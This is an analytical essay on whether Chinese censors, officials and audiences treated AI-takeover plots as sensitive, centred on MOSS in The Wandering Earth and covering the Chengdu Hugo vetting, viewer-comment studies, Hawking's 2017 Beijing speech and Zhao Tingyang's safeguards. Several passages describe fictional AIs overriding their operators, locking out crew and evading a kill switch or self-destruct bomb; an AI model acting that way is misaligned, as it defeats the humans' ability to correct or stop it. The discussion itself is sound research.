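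*The Wandering Earth* earned official honours as well as money. In 2019 it became the first science fiction film to win the top Golden Rooster award, best feature film, and in 2020 Frant Gwo won best director at the Hundred Flowers awards. Lin notes that the Party leadership authorises both awards and treats the film as a model for others. According to *China to make sci-fi films for the new era* (2020), La Peikang, vice chairman of the China Film Association, praised the film at a forum in September 2020 as proof of the success of Chinese film-makers and the Chinese film system. This source is an article reposted on a blog, but a month later Guangming Daily (2020) similarly credited the film with bringing Chinese production up to international standards.

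Neither of them praised or criticized the film for warning about AI. Their praise suggests that officials valued *The Wandering Earth* because China had managed to make it. This supports the weak version of the claim about fiction, but it is no evidence that officials considered MOSS a dangerous idea and chose to tolerate it.

On 7 August 2020 the China Film Administration and the science association issued guidance on how to make more films like it. RADII's *Chinese Film Authorities Put Sci-Fi at Heart of “Movie Superpower” Plan* describes an ambition to turn China from a film power into a film superpower. The guidance had ten measures:

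- To find more scripts, the two bodies wanted producers to adapt novels, comics and video games. They also proposed a screening union that science museums could join, according to China Daily's *China to further promote development of sci-fi films*.
- Guangming Daily adds recommended films for schools, training for film-makers, tax relief and easier loans.
- Scientists and engineers were to advise directors so that scripts would be credible. Ferrario, in *Beijing's new passion for science fiction*, compares this to the relationship between NASA and Hollywood.

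The help came with instructions, and the first priority was to "thoroughly study and implement Xi Jinping Thought", according to a Variety report quoted by Boing Boing (2020). Films were also meant to highlight Chinese values and innovation, spread scientific thinking and celebrate the spirit of scientists. None of these accounts mentions a rule about dangerous AI. A script in which Chinese engineers defeat a hostile computer would satisfy the guidance quite easily, but one in which they build the computer, ignore the warnings and lose to it might not. The instructions therefore affect which stories about AI attract support, even if they don't forbid any.

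Some people in the business doubted that official enthusiasm would produce better films, though makers of visual effects could benefit, according to *China’s authorities have new ideas for science fiction films with Chinese characteristics* (Shen, 2020). The director of *Shanghai Fortress*, another science fiction film of 2019, had already apologised to viewers for dashing their hopes for the genre.

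### The Hugo nominees in Chengdu

In October 2023 the World Science Fiction Convention, or Worldcon, took place in China for the first time. Fans normally organise and pay for it. Chen Qiufan told The Standard that this one was a "capitalistic initiative, coming top-down from the Chinese government", which wanted to use science fiction to advertise Chengdu. A museum designed by Zaha Hadid Architects was built in about a year to house the convention. Liu Cixin was a guest of honour. Companies signed investment deals worth about $1.09 billion at the event.

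Worldcon members also nominate and vote for the Hugo Awards. In January 2024 the organisers published the nomination figures, which showed that they had declared several candidates "not eligible" without explanation. One was R. F. Kuang's novel *Babel*, which had 810 nominations, easily enough to reach the final ballot. The others included the fan writer Paul Weimer, the novelist Xiran Jay Zhao and an episode of the television series *The Sandman*.

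*The 2023 Hugo Awards* (Barkley and Sanford, 2024) contains emails that partly explain what had happened. On 5 June 2023 Dave McCarty, the American who ran the awards, asked his Western colleagues to flag any work that might cause political trouble. When one asked which topics he meant, he answered "mentions of Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet, negatives of China" and said he would try to get better guidance. They went through books they had not read and years of social media posts. Their notes on Weimer wrongly listed a trip to Tibet; he had been to Nepal.

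It is still unclear who decided on the removals. McCarty said the government's only involvement was making the country's laws. Diane Lacey, the colleague who leaked the emails, guessed that business interests were responsible. Before the emails came out, former members of the convention's committee blamed mismanagement and doubted that the Chinese side had censored anything, according to an Esquire article quoted in SciFi4Me's *More Hugo Award Controversy*. The organisation that owns the awards' trademarks later censured McCarty and two others, Salon (2024) reports.

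A separate notice, apparently from the Party's propaganda department in Sichuan, Chengdu's province, suggests that officials also vetted works themselves. It describes three groups that checked 1,512 works for the convention for political, ethnic and religious problems, and proposed how to deal with 12 works on LGBT themes. Someone later deleted the notice, so Barkley and Sanford could not prove that it was genuine.

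AI is absent from both lists. McCarty's list is weak evidence because it was one foreigner's idea of what Chinese officials disliked, but it does show which topics a nervous organiser thought of first, four months before China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative. The Sichuan notice is better evidence if it is real. Many of the more than 1,500 works for a science fiction convention were probably about AI, yet the reviewers singled out only 12, for a reason unrelated to AI.

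### Policy in 2025 and 2026

Official support continued after the scandal. China's science fiction industry took in 126 billion yuan (about $18 billion) in 2025, nearly 16 per cent more than the year before, according to Ferrario. Video games brought in nearly 78 billion yuan, film and television just over eight billion, and literature about five billion. Officials who talk about science fiction today therefore often mean games and tourist attractions.

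The capital's plans have the same emphasis. Beijing Municipal Government's draft plan for the industry, *北京市促进科幻产业发展行动计划（2024-2027年）*, justifies support on the grounds that science fiction can promote scientific literacy, high-technology growth and China's strength in science. The city wants a cluster of companies around a former steelworks in Shijingshan district. Beijing's science commission invited bids for a virtual copy of the site, covering at least 50,000 square metres, in which more than 10,000 digital characters could interact. Officials delivering this project will care much more about visitors and computing power than about whether a computer in a novel turns on its owners.

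Chen Qiufan's career shows how the status of AI warnings has changed. In 2014 he told ChinaFile that his novel *The Waste Tide* covered subjects, such as pollution and the gulf between rich and poor, that he could not have published as mainstream fiction. He is now deputy head of the science fiction committee of the China Writers Association, the official body for authors. *人工智能时代的科幻创作* (Chen Qiufan, 2025), an essay in a journal on the science association's platform, quotes Xi several times and calls for China to win "narrative sovereignty" over how the world imagines technology. Xi told a conference in 2024 that safety must be the baseline for the digital world, which Chen takes to mean that science fiction should pay constant attention to the risks of AI and warn of them.

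A novelist can thus present a warning about AI as support for the state's own policy. Chen warns mostly about unfair contracts for authors, cultural bias and people's loss of purpose, and he does not discuss a machine seizing power. His essay appeared well after the official endorsement in 2023, so it cannot show how safe the same advice would have been in 2018.

### Why the genre had room

Chen and Jessica Imbach, a scholar at the University of Zurich, both trace the genre's early freedom to its low status. Chen told The Standard that science fiction benefited from being seen as something for children and young adults. "There was a lot of freedom because nobody was reading sci-fi," Imbach said. She said the genre's new popularity brought more scrutiny, and that a film with a huge budget is "much more complicated" than a book with a small print run. In 2019, Ken Liu also said that it had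 become much harder for him to discuss Chinese authors' work without causing them trouble.

Circulation figures support the claim that science fiction had low status. In 2014 *Science Fiction World* had about 200,000 readers, mostly schoolchildren and students, and had lost half its circulation in a decade. But "whatever they wanted" is too strong. Ma Boyong had to disguise the setting of his story as New York in 2005, when the genre was marginal, and *Taiwan Drifts* did not get into print despite the genre's low sales.

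A small audience cannot explain why MOSS was allowed. The Three-Body trilogy had sold 500,000 copies by 2014 and some four million a few years later, while the 2019 film sold around 100 million tickets and went through a complete state review. If scrutiny grew with popularity and AI takeover was a sensitive idea, reviewers should have removed it from this film. Imbach's account still fits if the extra scrutiny focused on other things, such as how China and its leaders appear. The film-makers may have dealt with those before they submitted anything, for instance by having a foreign official give up on the Earth.

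Distance in time and space is a more promising explanation for fiction in general. Chan Koonchung told ChinaFile that Chinese intellectuals used to write about history as a fable for the present, and that a younger generation was using science fiction in the same way. An official who objects to a story set on another planet has to admit that he recognised his own government in it. But the protection is limited. *China 2185* is set about 160 years from now and has never found a publisher, presumably because Mao is in it, whereas *The Waste Tide* came out on the mainland although it is set in the 2020s on an island off the Chinese coast.

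A far-future setting also gives less political cover to a story about AI than to one about inequality. A writer who moves migrant workers to the far future is disguising a real problem that readers are meant to recognize. In 2019, there was no real counterpart to MOSS, the computer in *The Wandering Earth*, for the film to disguise. The film is set in 2075 because its plot needs the characters to be passing Jupiter then, and it would have been no more politically dangerous if the computer had gone wrong in 2030.

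A foreign or global setting matters more, because it determines who is to blame. MOSS serves a world government, so its behaviour reflects on no Chinese institution. The rogue firewall, by contrast, belongs to the Chinese state and makes its ministries look foolish. The real test would be a cinema film in which an AI built by a Chinese ministry escapes control and the Party cannot stop it. No such film is known to have been released or refused. So far, the *Wandering Earth* films show at most that the authorities accept films in which an AI takeover happens to humanity in general.

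Science fiction's usefulness to science policy explains well why the authorities promote it. The film law, the 2020 guidance and the Beijing plan all connect science fiction with scientific education or industry. The State Council's reasons for making this connection went beyond film. Its outline for raising scientific literacy, *全民科学素质行动规划纲要（2021—2035年）* (2021), quotes Xi as saying that popularising science is as important as innovation. ThePrint's columnist thinks Beijing backed AI and future technology as themes precisely because they suit its plans for national revival.

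However, officials took little notice of science fiction in the 1990s and early 2000s, so its later usefulness to them cannot explain the freedom it had then. That usefulness might even have given them a reason to object to MOSS, since a government that wants children to become AI engineers could reasonably prefer a friendlier computer. Officials still gave the film their highest awards. Either the villain did not bother them, or they thought that a spectacular film would attract people to science whatever its computer did.

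Low status and distance therefore explain reasonably well what magazines could print when the genre was small, and global settings and usefulness do the same for what cinemas could show once it was large. These factors explain why science fiction could deal with pollution, poverty or the Cultural Revolution when other writing had more trouble. They are needed to explain why MOSS survived censorship only if the idea of AI escaping human control was sensitive, and none of the documented cases suggests that it was.

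### Why a lack of known cuts proves little

There is no known case in which Chinese officials cut a plot about AI taking over or rejected a work because of one. The simplest explanation is that they did not mind such plots. Writers may also have avoided the riskier versions, in which Chinese leaders lose control of a Chinese system, so officials never had to reject them. Or officials may have demanded cuts without the public learning of it. The film authority announces its approvals but sends its refusals only to the producer, and producers who hope to make another film have little reason to publicize them.

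A simple calculation shows how strong the silence is as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that each cut independently has a one-in-five chance of eventually becoming public, through a leak or an interview. The chance that all of them stay secret is then 0.8 raised to the power of the number of cuts.

| Cuts actually made | Chance that none becomes public |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 10 | 11% |
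| 20 | 1% |

On these assumptions, the lack of known cases makes it unlikely that censors were routinely removing AI takeovers, but it is almost no evidence about whether they did so once or twice. If only one cut in fifty becomes public, there is about an 82 per cent chance that all ten of ten cuts would stay secret.

The calculation leaves out self-censorship, because censors cannot cut a scene that nobody wrote. Early drafts of the two *Wandering Earth* scripts and the experts' written opinions on the finished films would help here. If a draft had given MOSS a Chinese owner, it would matter a good deal who changed that and why.

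## How Chinese viewers discussed MOSS

The experts who approved *The Wandering Earth* for release did not publish their opinions of MOSS, but Chinese viewers discuss films publicly online. They rate films on the review site Douban, argue about them on the microblog Weibo and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and post comments that appear over the video on sites such as Bilibili. If many of them took MOSS as a warning about real machines, these sites should still hold some sign of it. Comments posted between February 2019 and November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, would be the most useful evidence.

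The best-documented argument from those years was about how many stars the patriotic blockbuster *The Wandering Earth* deserved, rather than about MOSS. It lasted for much of February 2019.

### The one-star war of February 2019

After the film opened on 5 February, its Douban score fell from 8.4 to 7.9. The top review on its page gave it one star and a failing grade. About 28,000 readers marked that review as useful and 36,000 as not useful, so the film's critics were probably a large minority.

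According to RADII, the quarrel grew from 10 February, when a wave of one-star ratings reached Douban. Some raters admitted they had not seen the film, or said they just disliked Wu Jing, who plays the astronaut Liu Peiqiang and had directed and starred in the patriotic action film *Wolf Warrior 2*. Defenders responded with five-star ratings. Some devoted film lovers then added more one-star ratings because they wanted Douban to remain a place for reviewing films, not fighting over ideology. In the end, both sides blamed Douban and gave its app one star in the app stores.

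The government had helped politicize *The Wandering Earth*. When reporters asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying why Zhang Yimou's *One Second* had dropped out of the Berlin film festival, she suggested that they watch *The Wandering Earth*. After that, giving it a low rating could look like criticism of the state.

Some viewers also suspected that people were being paid to lower the film's rating. Laurie Chen (2019), in *Chinese sci-fi blockbuster The Wandering Earth attacked by trolls in one-star wars*, reported offers of cash for bad reviews on Douban. Other users claimed that people who had praised the film were taking bribes to change their ratings. TechNode (2019) relayed Douban's denial, which said that only four of the users who wrote the 500 top-rated reviews had changed their rating by more than one star. This suggests that bribery of prominent reviewers was rare, but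 the figure excludes the far more numerous people who gave a star rating and wrote little or nothing. According to The Paper, Douban's founder had conceded in 2015 that paid posters existed but said they could hardly move a film's score.

On 15 February Afra Wang (2019) described the same split in an essay for the Financial Times' Chinese website. Hardcore science fiction fans gave the film five stars, while critics disgusted by "Wolf Warrior"-style nationalism gave it one. She also saw many parallels with present-day China. The hero's son resembles the millions of children whose parents leave them with grandparents to work in distant cities, and the underground tunnels and dusty trucks resemble a coal mine. Some viewers had noticed that the foreign teams at the Sulawesi engine arrive in the same order as foreign aid did after the Wenchuan earthquake of 2008.

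The comparison with the Wenchuan earthquake shows that some Chinese viewers watched closely and connected the film with real events, as the strong version of the claim about fiction requires.

Chuang (2019), a left-wing publication about China, placed the quarrel in a wider political setting, writing that August that right-wing discourse was becoming more common on the Chinese internet, especially among young people. *Fan translation and film criticism in China*, a journal article, examines Chinese translations of one English-language review and how fans used translation to shape the film's reputation online. Viewers quarrelled over other films too. In *Analysis of the Polarization of Sentiment in Chinese Film Reviews*, Qin analysed Douban reviews of 28 films because Chinese audiences sometimes vent their feelings at one another more than they discuss the films.

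RADII's account of the quarrel is mostly about patriotism and the ratings, though RADII did not count comments. It briefly mentions the awkward acting of some younger cast members and the holes in the plot. The reporter jokingly ends the story of the ratings war with MOSS's line about not expecting humans to be rational. The line fits the occasion, but it is a comment about people rather than about AI.

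### A safety reminder and some physics

People seem to have quoted the film's trucks more than any other machine in those weeks. The giant vehicles repeat an automatic rhyming reminder, which says roughly that there are thousands of roads but safety comes first, and that careless driving ends with one's family in tears. RADII calls it the first element of the plot to go viral. Two navigation apps soon played it to drivers, the ride-hailing company Didi used variations of it, and highway signs around Chongqing, Suzhou and Shanghai displayed it to people driving home for the holiday.

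A line from the film could therefore spread within days to people who had not seen it. This one came from a polite, obedient machine that gives good advice.

Some viewers debated how the film's science compared with real science. RADII's examples are nuclear fusion, laser solid forming (a way of building metal parts with a laser) and the Roche limit, the distance at which a planet's gravity pulls a smaller body apart, which affects whether the Earth could pass so close to Jupiter. RADII does not list the question of whether a station's computer could lock out its crew. However, its list is one magazine's selection two weeks after the film opened, and discussions of the plot could have begun later.

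### Did MOSS rebel?

*In “The Wandering Earth” Do We Encounter a Defection by MOSS?* makes the clearest connection between MOSS and real machines in its subtitle, which calls for early warning of rebellion in command systems. It moves from a puzzle in the plot to a warning about real equipment, which is the kind of reasoning that the strong version of the claim predicts.

The title does not show when the text was written, however. A text from 2019 would be good evidence that the first film prompted someone to worry about real systems. One from after January 2023 would be weaker evidence, because by then MOSS had confessed in the sequel and ChatGPT had made AI a daily topic. Someone whose job involves worrying about command systems is also not a typical filmgoer.

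An ordinary fan used MOSS quite differently in a long Douban comment about another film, apparently the French animation *Mars Express* (2023). If so, the comment was written after the sequel. The fan had watched that film twice and wanted to work out the centuries of history behind it. The fan speculated that the quantum computer people first used to colonise the Moon was as intelligent as MOSS, and that an AI base on the Moon then designed and built the robots. The fan also asked whether this "first-generation moss" would have a consciousness of its own, or even a personality, and whether it would rebel against human rule and found a society of robots.

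By this time, the viewer was using MOSS as a kind of common noun, writing of "a moss" much as an English speaker might write of "a Frankenstein". The viewer also treats rebellion as an open question, which suggests that they did not think intelligence alone would produce it. But the questions are all about how to fill in an imaginary history, and the viewer goes from them to the many science fiction ideas that the film could combine. The viewer offers no opinion in the comment about any existing system.

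Much the same is true of theories about who caused the disasters in the sequel. The Peliplat reviewer who noticed the red dot in the first and last shots was solving a puzzle that the director had set. A viewer can solve such a puzzle ingeniously without having any view about AI.

Whether MOSS was right to abandon the Earth is a separate question from whether it obeyed. Liu Cixin's readers had argued fiercely over Cheng Xin's mercy in the last volume of the Three-Body trilogy, so Chinese audiences will debate a terrible choice when a story leaves room for it. The film leaves less room because the rescue succeeds, and anyone who defends MOSS has to defend a computer that was wrong about the facts. The debate depends on viewers who judge the decision by what MOSS and the government knew at the time, and they are more likely to write on Zhihu than to leave a star rating.

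### The discussion after the 2023 sequel

National pride was again prominent when *The Wandering Earth 2* came out. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese commentators hail propaganda win for blockbuster ‘The Wandering Earth II’* describes social media users attacking a review in The New York Times and claiming that China's success had "rattled" the West. The American government funds the station, and its article focused on propaganda, so it may have left out people who discussed MOSS. Deng Yuwen, who wrote the commentary on Wenxuecity, also concentrated on the rivalry between China and the United States. He suggested that science fiction suited the authorities so well because it avoids ideological tangles and can show a new China exploring the future, whereas films about China's present or the Party's past have trouble with the censors.

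Newspapers wrote more about the technology. On 29 January 2023, a week after the film opened, Haixia Dushi Bao, a newspaper in Fujian province, asked scientists whether the film's inventions could become real. It mentioned an "all-seeing" quantum computer alongside the engines, the space elevator and the robots. Its discussion of AI began with Benben, an endearing robot dog.

Chen Xiaoping, a professor at the University of Science and Technology of China, told the paper that AI had already entered ordinary homes, and that some robots could learn, perceive and even make decisions to a degree. He said further discussion was needed on whether future AI could or should work on the same principles as human intelligence, and on what this would do to people. The paper then described the government's plan for the robot industry, which aimed for revenue to grow by more than 20 per cent a year. The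 sequel led a local newspaper to print a scientist's doubts about where AI was going, but only in one cautious sentence.

Chen's comment also shows why the later evidence is hard to interpret. He made it in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, when the film was only one of several reasons for a reporter to interview a professor about AI.

### What 450,000 comments can show

The largest study of how viewers reacted uses on-screen comments, which Chinese users call *danmu* and researchers usually call by the Japanese name *danmaku*. Guo (2025), in *The Gray Area*, describes them as real-time comments that appear over the video and may cover a popular scene. They are useful evidence because people write them while watching, and each one is attached to a particular moment in the film.

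Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Danmaku Analytics via a BERT-SVM Fusion Model*, analysed 450,000 such comments on the two films. To sort the comments by feeling, they used BERT, a language model that turns each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning in context. They then trained a second program to separate positive comments from negative ones. Because one kind was much rarer than the other, they created artificial examples of it so that the program would not learn to ignore it. The program's classifications matched the correct labels 92.6 per cent of the time.

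To find out what the comments were about, the researchers grouped similar ones and ran a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur in the same texts. If "Moon", "engine" and "explode" often appear together, the model puts them in one topic, and a researcher names it.

Lin and colleagues found a higher proportion of positive comments on the sequel than on the first film. Discussion also moved towards more advanced science fiction ideas, especially digital life and the falling Moon. Their summary does not include the share of comments that were about AI or MOSS.

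The shift towards discussing digital life is limited evidence that viewers' beliefs changed. The sequel has a long plot about a dead girl whose father uploads her mind, and the first film has nothing similar, so viewers would have written more about digital life even if their beliefs had stayed the same. The emotion in that plot is mostly about grief and whether a copy of a child is the child, so a viewer can be deeply moved by it without ever wondering whether people can switch off 550W.

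Sorting comments into positive and negative does not help much either, because someone who writes that MOSS is terrifying may be praising the film. If the error rate held across the whole collection, the program would also have misclassified about 33,000 comments. That many errors would have little effect on a comparison of two films, but they could greatly affect findings about a rare theme.

Viewers can add on-screen comments to any minute of the 2019 film long after its release. After the 2023 sequel, some surely went back, knowing what MOSS would confess to, and wrote warnings over its first appearance. A researcher who wants to know what people thought before 2023 therefore has to separate the comments by posting date as well as by film.

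A fairly simple study could measure how often viewers related MOSS to real AI. Two people would independently read a random sample of dated comments about MOSS and mark each one that mentions a real system, company or laboratory, or says whether people could control such a machine in real life. If none of 300 sampled comments did, the true share would very probably be below 1 per cent. That would still allow up to 4,500 such remarks among 450,000 comments, so a writer could quote many worried viewers and give a false impression of what most were thinking.

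Studies of foreign viewers cannot replace evidence from Chinese viewers. *Identity and Resonance* (Zhang and Liu, 2023) found that IMDb reviewers of *The Wandering Earth 2* wrote about its cinematic technology and characters, among other themes. *A Corpus-Based Analysis of Overseas Reviews of The Wandering Earth* (He, 2026) used IMDb reviews of the first film. Both studies examined how a Chinese film was received abroad, by reviewers who had grown up with HAL 9000 and the Terminator.

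### What deletion could hide

Only comments that survived moderation can still be read on Douban and Bilibili, so they overrepresent what moderators allowed. Chen reports that in February 2019 moderators removed thousands of comments about the film and banned nearly 50 users for breaking guidelines. Most of these removals were probably attempts to calm a ratings war. They must have removed some of the angriest remarks about patriotism, in which case MOSS takes up a slightly larger share of the surviving discussion than of the original.

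The best-known research on political censorship in China suggests that posts about a fictional computer were fairly safe from deletion. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could reach them, then checked later which had been deleted. Censors were no more likely to delete harsh criticism of the state than other posts. They focused on posts about events that might bring crowds together, including posts that supported the government. In *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014), the same researchers wrote their own posts, submitted them at random to many sites, and found the same pattern.

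King and his colleagues first collected data in 2011, before Xi Jinping came to power, and the rules have tightened since. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019) also argued that some of the apparent tolerance came from subjects on which the government had invited comments. Criticism may therefore have been riskier than King and his colleagues thought. But an argument about whether MOSS obeyed its orders neither criticises the government nor calls for protests, so on either account censors would have little reason to target it. They would have more reason to target a post that compared MOSS with the Party.

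Deletion would also have to be very thorough to hide a popular theme. Let a be the true share of comments that connect MOSS with real AI, s the share of those that survive, and t the share of all other comments that survive. Among surviving comments, the share that makes this connection is sa / (sa + (1 − a)t). The table assumes, for illustration, that a is 20 per cent and t is 90 per cent.

| Proportion of AI comments that survive (s) | Share a reader would see |
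|---|---|
| 90% | 20% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 5% | 1% |

Even if moderators had deleted half of all comments about real AI, the theme would still be easy to find. They would have had to delete about nine in ten to make it look marginal, and fans would probably have complained about losing that many harmless posts about a film. The more serious gap is in the few comments that mixed AI with politics, which moderators had a reason to remove and which may have been the most interesting.

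### Xu Yingjin and the charge of needless panic

Before ChatGPT was released, Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued that science fiction films misinterpret AI and give the public needless hopes and needless panic about it. His article, *阐释的偏差*, appeared in an academic journal in August 2022.

He argues that a drama needs vivid characters, science fiction should teach some science, and a film about AI must put AI at the centre of the story. The last two requirements conflict because the inner workings of AI are mathematical. An audience may follow a short explanation of cloned dinosaurs but would not sit through five minutes on a convolutional neural network. Film-makers therefore turn the machine into a character with a face, a temperament and values, which suits the drama but teaches people almost nothing about AI.

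Xu thinks this produces three false beliefs: that AI normally looks like a human being, that it can see the whole world from above and may oppress individuals for the greater good, and that it easily learns to talk and sympathise with people. His main example of the second is VIKI, the computer in the American film *I, Robot*, which concludes that it must kill some people to protect humanity. Xu objects that calculating fast does not mean knowing everything. VIKI divides the world's resources by the number of people and finds that there isn't enough for everyone, but it ignores that people also produce things and that ageing populations may shrink. It also has to assume some theory of ethics, though humans have never agreed on one.

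The objection applies fairly well to MOSS, which also reached a terrible conclusion from an incomplete calculation. But showing that such a machine would reason badly does not show that it is safe. VIKI is dangerous because it controls an army of robots, and MOSS because it controls the station's doors and thrusters. MOSS is more alarming if it is wrong about the Earth's chances of survival than if it is right, because it can fly the station away in either case.

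Xu then looks for the effects of these films outside the cinema and offers three cases:

- Sophia, a robot with a human face, became famous around the world and received Saudi citizenship in 2017, although it combined speech software with a chatbot that could handle only a limited range of subjects.
- The press presented AlphaGo's victories at Go as victories of machines over humans, although the program could do nothing except play Go.
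- The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots expresses what Xu considers an excessive fear of weapons that fire by themselves. He thinks its supporters imagine something like the drones in the film *Oblivion*.

In the first two cases, people were too impressed by AI, so only the third supports Xu's charge of needless panic. Even for that case, he gives no survey of the campaign's supporters and no evidence that they got their fears from films. The campaign's founders formed their coalition in October 2012, about six months before *Oblivion* reached cinemas.

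He also argues that people would still choose where an autonomous drone flies and which targets it may attack, and that no organisation has a motive to develop a firing system wholly outside human control. Organisations probably do lack that motive, but loss of control seldom requires it. In *China 2185*, for example, the citizens connected six dead men to the national network because they cared about rights.

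One of his three corrections was soon out of date. In August 2022, Xu wrote that existing methods could hardly produce software that chats as freely as the operating system in the American film *Her*, and ChatGPT was released that November. His point that a program can recognise happiness without ever being happy still holds, since it does not depend on how well the program talks.

Xu never mentions the Chinese film *The Wandering Earth*, although he was writing three and a half years after it had sold around 100 million tickets. He discusses American films and series and a Japanese comedy about a robot girlfriend. He set out to discuss works with worldwide influence, which may explain the omission. Still, if educated Chinese people in 2022 had mainly associated AI risk with MOSS, the film's menacing computer, he would have had good reason to include it.

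He wanted film-makers to learn from AI specialists and specialists to help make films, much as the official guidance of 2020 had proposed. He did not ask anyone to ban such films, and he credited films with winning AI more support from business and government.

### What surveys and experiments add

Films do not appear to have caused widespread panic about AI in China, judging by a poll taken between the two *Wandering Earth* films. In late 2021 the polling company Ipsos surveyed adults in 28 countries for the World Economic Forum. In China 78 per cent agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, the highest figure of any country in the poll, compared with 35 per cent in the United States.

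These figures are evidence against a general panic about AI, but they don't rule out a narrower fear. Ipsos asked about products, and a person can be delighted with a translation app and still think that a far more powerful system might escape control. Ipsos also polled online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole.

Better evidence of a link between frightening films and opinions about AI comes from Americans. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran an experiment within a survey about autonomous weapons. People who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. Among keen viewers, the link was stronger when the researchers asked about films before weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds.

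This gives some support to Xu's suspicion about killer robots, since films may affect what people think of them. It does not show that the opposition is needless, because that depends on the weapons. The researchers also could not control which films people had seen over their lives, and those who already distrust armed machines may enjoy stories in which the machines are the villains. The researchers controlled only the order of the questions, which shows that a reminder can affect an answer given a few minutes later.

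None of these studies isolates the effect of *The Wandering Earth*. To do that, a researcher could show one group the scenes in which MOSS locks out the astronaut, show another the rescue at Sulawesi, and ask both the same questions about real AI. The researcher would need to ask again months later, because any fright may not last. Deng Yuwen, who watched the first film in China, admits on Wenxuecity that he had long forgotten what it was about by the time he saw the sequel.

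## The same warning outside fiction

Chinese readers could also encounter the idea that AI might destroy humanity outside fiction. The British physicist Stephen Hawking raised it at a Beijing technology conference in April 2017, nearly two years before MOSS appeared in cinemas. The Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang called superintelligence a threat to human existence in an essay that appeared in English translation in 2018. If the authorities took no action against either man, then the warning was permitted in nonfiction too.

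### Stephen Hawking in Beijing

The Global Mobile Internet Conference (GMIC) is an annual event for technology companies. According to *GMIC北京2017霍金教授演讲* (2017), a page on the web portal China.com, the founder and the chief executive of the Chinese company that organizes it visited Hawking in Britain in early April 2017. Hawking prepared a video speech for them and answered eight questions. *Day one of GMIC* (Shao, 2017) describes him opening the conference on a big screen on 27 April.

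Hawking saw no real difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, so in theory a computer could match human intelligence and then exceed it. Such an AI could redesign itself faster and faster, while people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. It might also develop a will that conflicts with theirs. Hawking did not claim to know whether people would get unlimited help from AI or be "ignored by it and side-lined, or conceivably destroyed by it".

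The first step shows that such a machine is possible, but not that it would want anything people do not want. Hawking said only that it could want such things.

Hawking distinguished this danger from nearer ones such as driverless cars, autonomous weapons, surveillance and lost jobs. His long-term concern was that humans would lose control of AI through the rise of superintelligences that do not act as humans wish. He said existing tools for directing AI, including reinforcement learning (training a program with rewards), were inadequate, and researchers had to find and test better ones. The Chinese translation uses 失控 for this danger, and here the word clearly means machines escaping human authority. Later in the speech, Hawking blurred the distinction by repeating his warning that AI could end the human race and giving the example of powerful autonomous weapons, which somebody might still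 command.

Most of the eight questions strayed from the subject. Kai-Fu Lee, head of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, thought people were harder to restrain than AI and asked how to rein in the internet giants. Fu Sheng of the app company Cheetah Mobile asked whether the soul was a form of quantum. Zhang Yaqin, president of the search company Baidu, asked what would come after data-driven computing. The physicist Zhang Shoucheng asked which human achievements Hawking would describe to aliens on the back of an envelope, and Hawking chose two mathematical theorems.

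Nobody asked how a superintelligence might escape or how to stop one. Hawking returned to the point himself when a Weibo user asked what would drive the next revolution, saying "we must make sure we control AI not it us". Yet when the musician and investor Hu Haiquan asked which human-made disasters might wipe out humanity, Hawking listed overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water, but not AI. The questioners may have avoided the subject out of caution, or people who build and fund technology companies may just have found other subjects more interesting.

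Chinese media reported the alarming part of Hawking's speech. The next day, CGTN published *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017). CGTN is the state broadcaster's international arm and this report was in English, so coverage in Chinese is better evidence of what the authorities allowed at home. China.com carried the speech in its games section on 30 April. On 5 May The Intellectual, an online science magazine founded by three scholars, published the full text with the video, and the page was still up in June 2026.

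The Intellectual printed the English and Chinese together, paragraph by paragraph, so readers could easily have spotted a cut. The Chinese is sometimes stronger than the original. Hawking said that AI "would take off on its own", but in the Chinese version he warns of what happens once AI breaks free of its restraints. He also joked that a kill switch had not helped the scientists aboard the ship with HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "but that was fiction". The translator left out the kill switch and wrote that HAL had not let the scientists into the capsule, which happens to be quite close to what MOSS does to Liu Peiqiang.

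One softened phrase does concern the state. Hawking told Lee that unbreakable encryption would protect privacy but that the security services would object. The Chinese version translates "security services" as 安全服务, which sounds more like a product than a government agency. The translator made other slips, so this was probably clumsiness.

Hawking also urged his audience to join together in calling for international treaties or signing letters to governments. Gary King and his colleagues had found that Chinese censors cared most about posts that might bring people together. Hawking's sentence stayed in the speech even though it was the riskiest by that standard.

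Hawking could give this warning more safely than most speakers, however, because he was a world-famous foreigner, a Chinese company had invited him, and he criticised no Chinese institution. A little-known Chinese engineer who gave the same speech about Baidu's laboratories might have had more trouble. In Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post (2017) presented the speech more pointedly, as a warning to China while its companies raced Western rivals.

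### Zhao Tingyang's conditions for superintelligence

Zhao Tingyang is in some ways a better test because he works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution. Ding devoted an issue of his newsletter on Chinese AI to Zhao's essay. The issue's title, *The Bostrom of China?*, compares Zhao with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014).

According to Ding's summary, Zhao discusses four near-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, weaker relations between people, and AI weapons. He treats superintelligence separately, as a long-term risk to human existence, and sets out conditions for safety.

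One condition is practically boundless energy, perhaps from very efficient solar power, so that humans and a superintelligence need not compete for it. This would remove one motive for conflict, but a machine might still compete with humans for the land under the solar panels, or resist people who wanted to switch it off.

Another safeguard is a bomb inside the AI that destroys it if it tries to modify its own programming. Unlike Cheng Xin's deterrent in Liu Cixin's trilogy, it does not depend on a person's willingness to trigger it. But it guards only against self-modification. MOSS, as the first film presents it, follows its existing instructions and would never set the bomb off. An AI clever enough to rewrite itself might also find the bomb first. And if a country depended on the system, destroying it could do as much damage as the shutdown at the end of *China 2185*.

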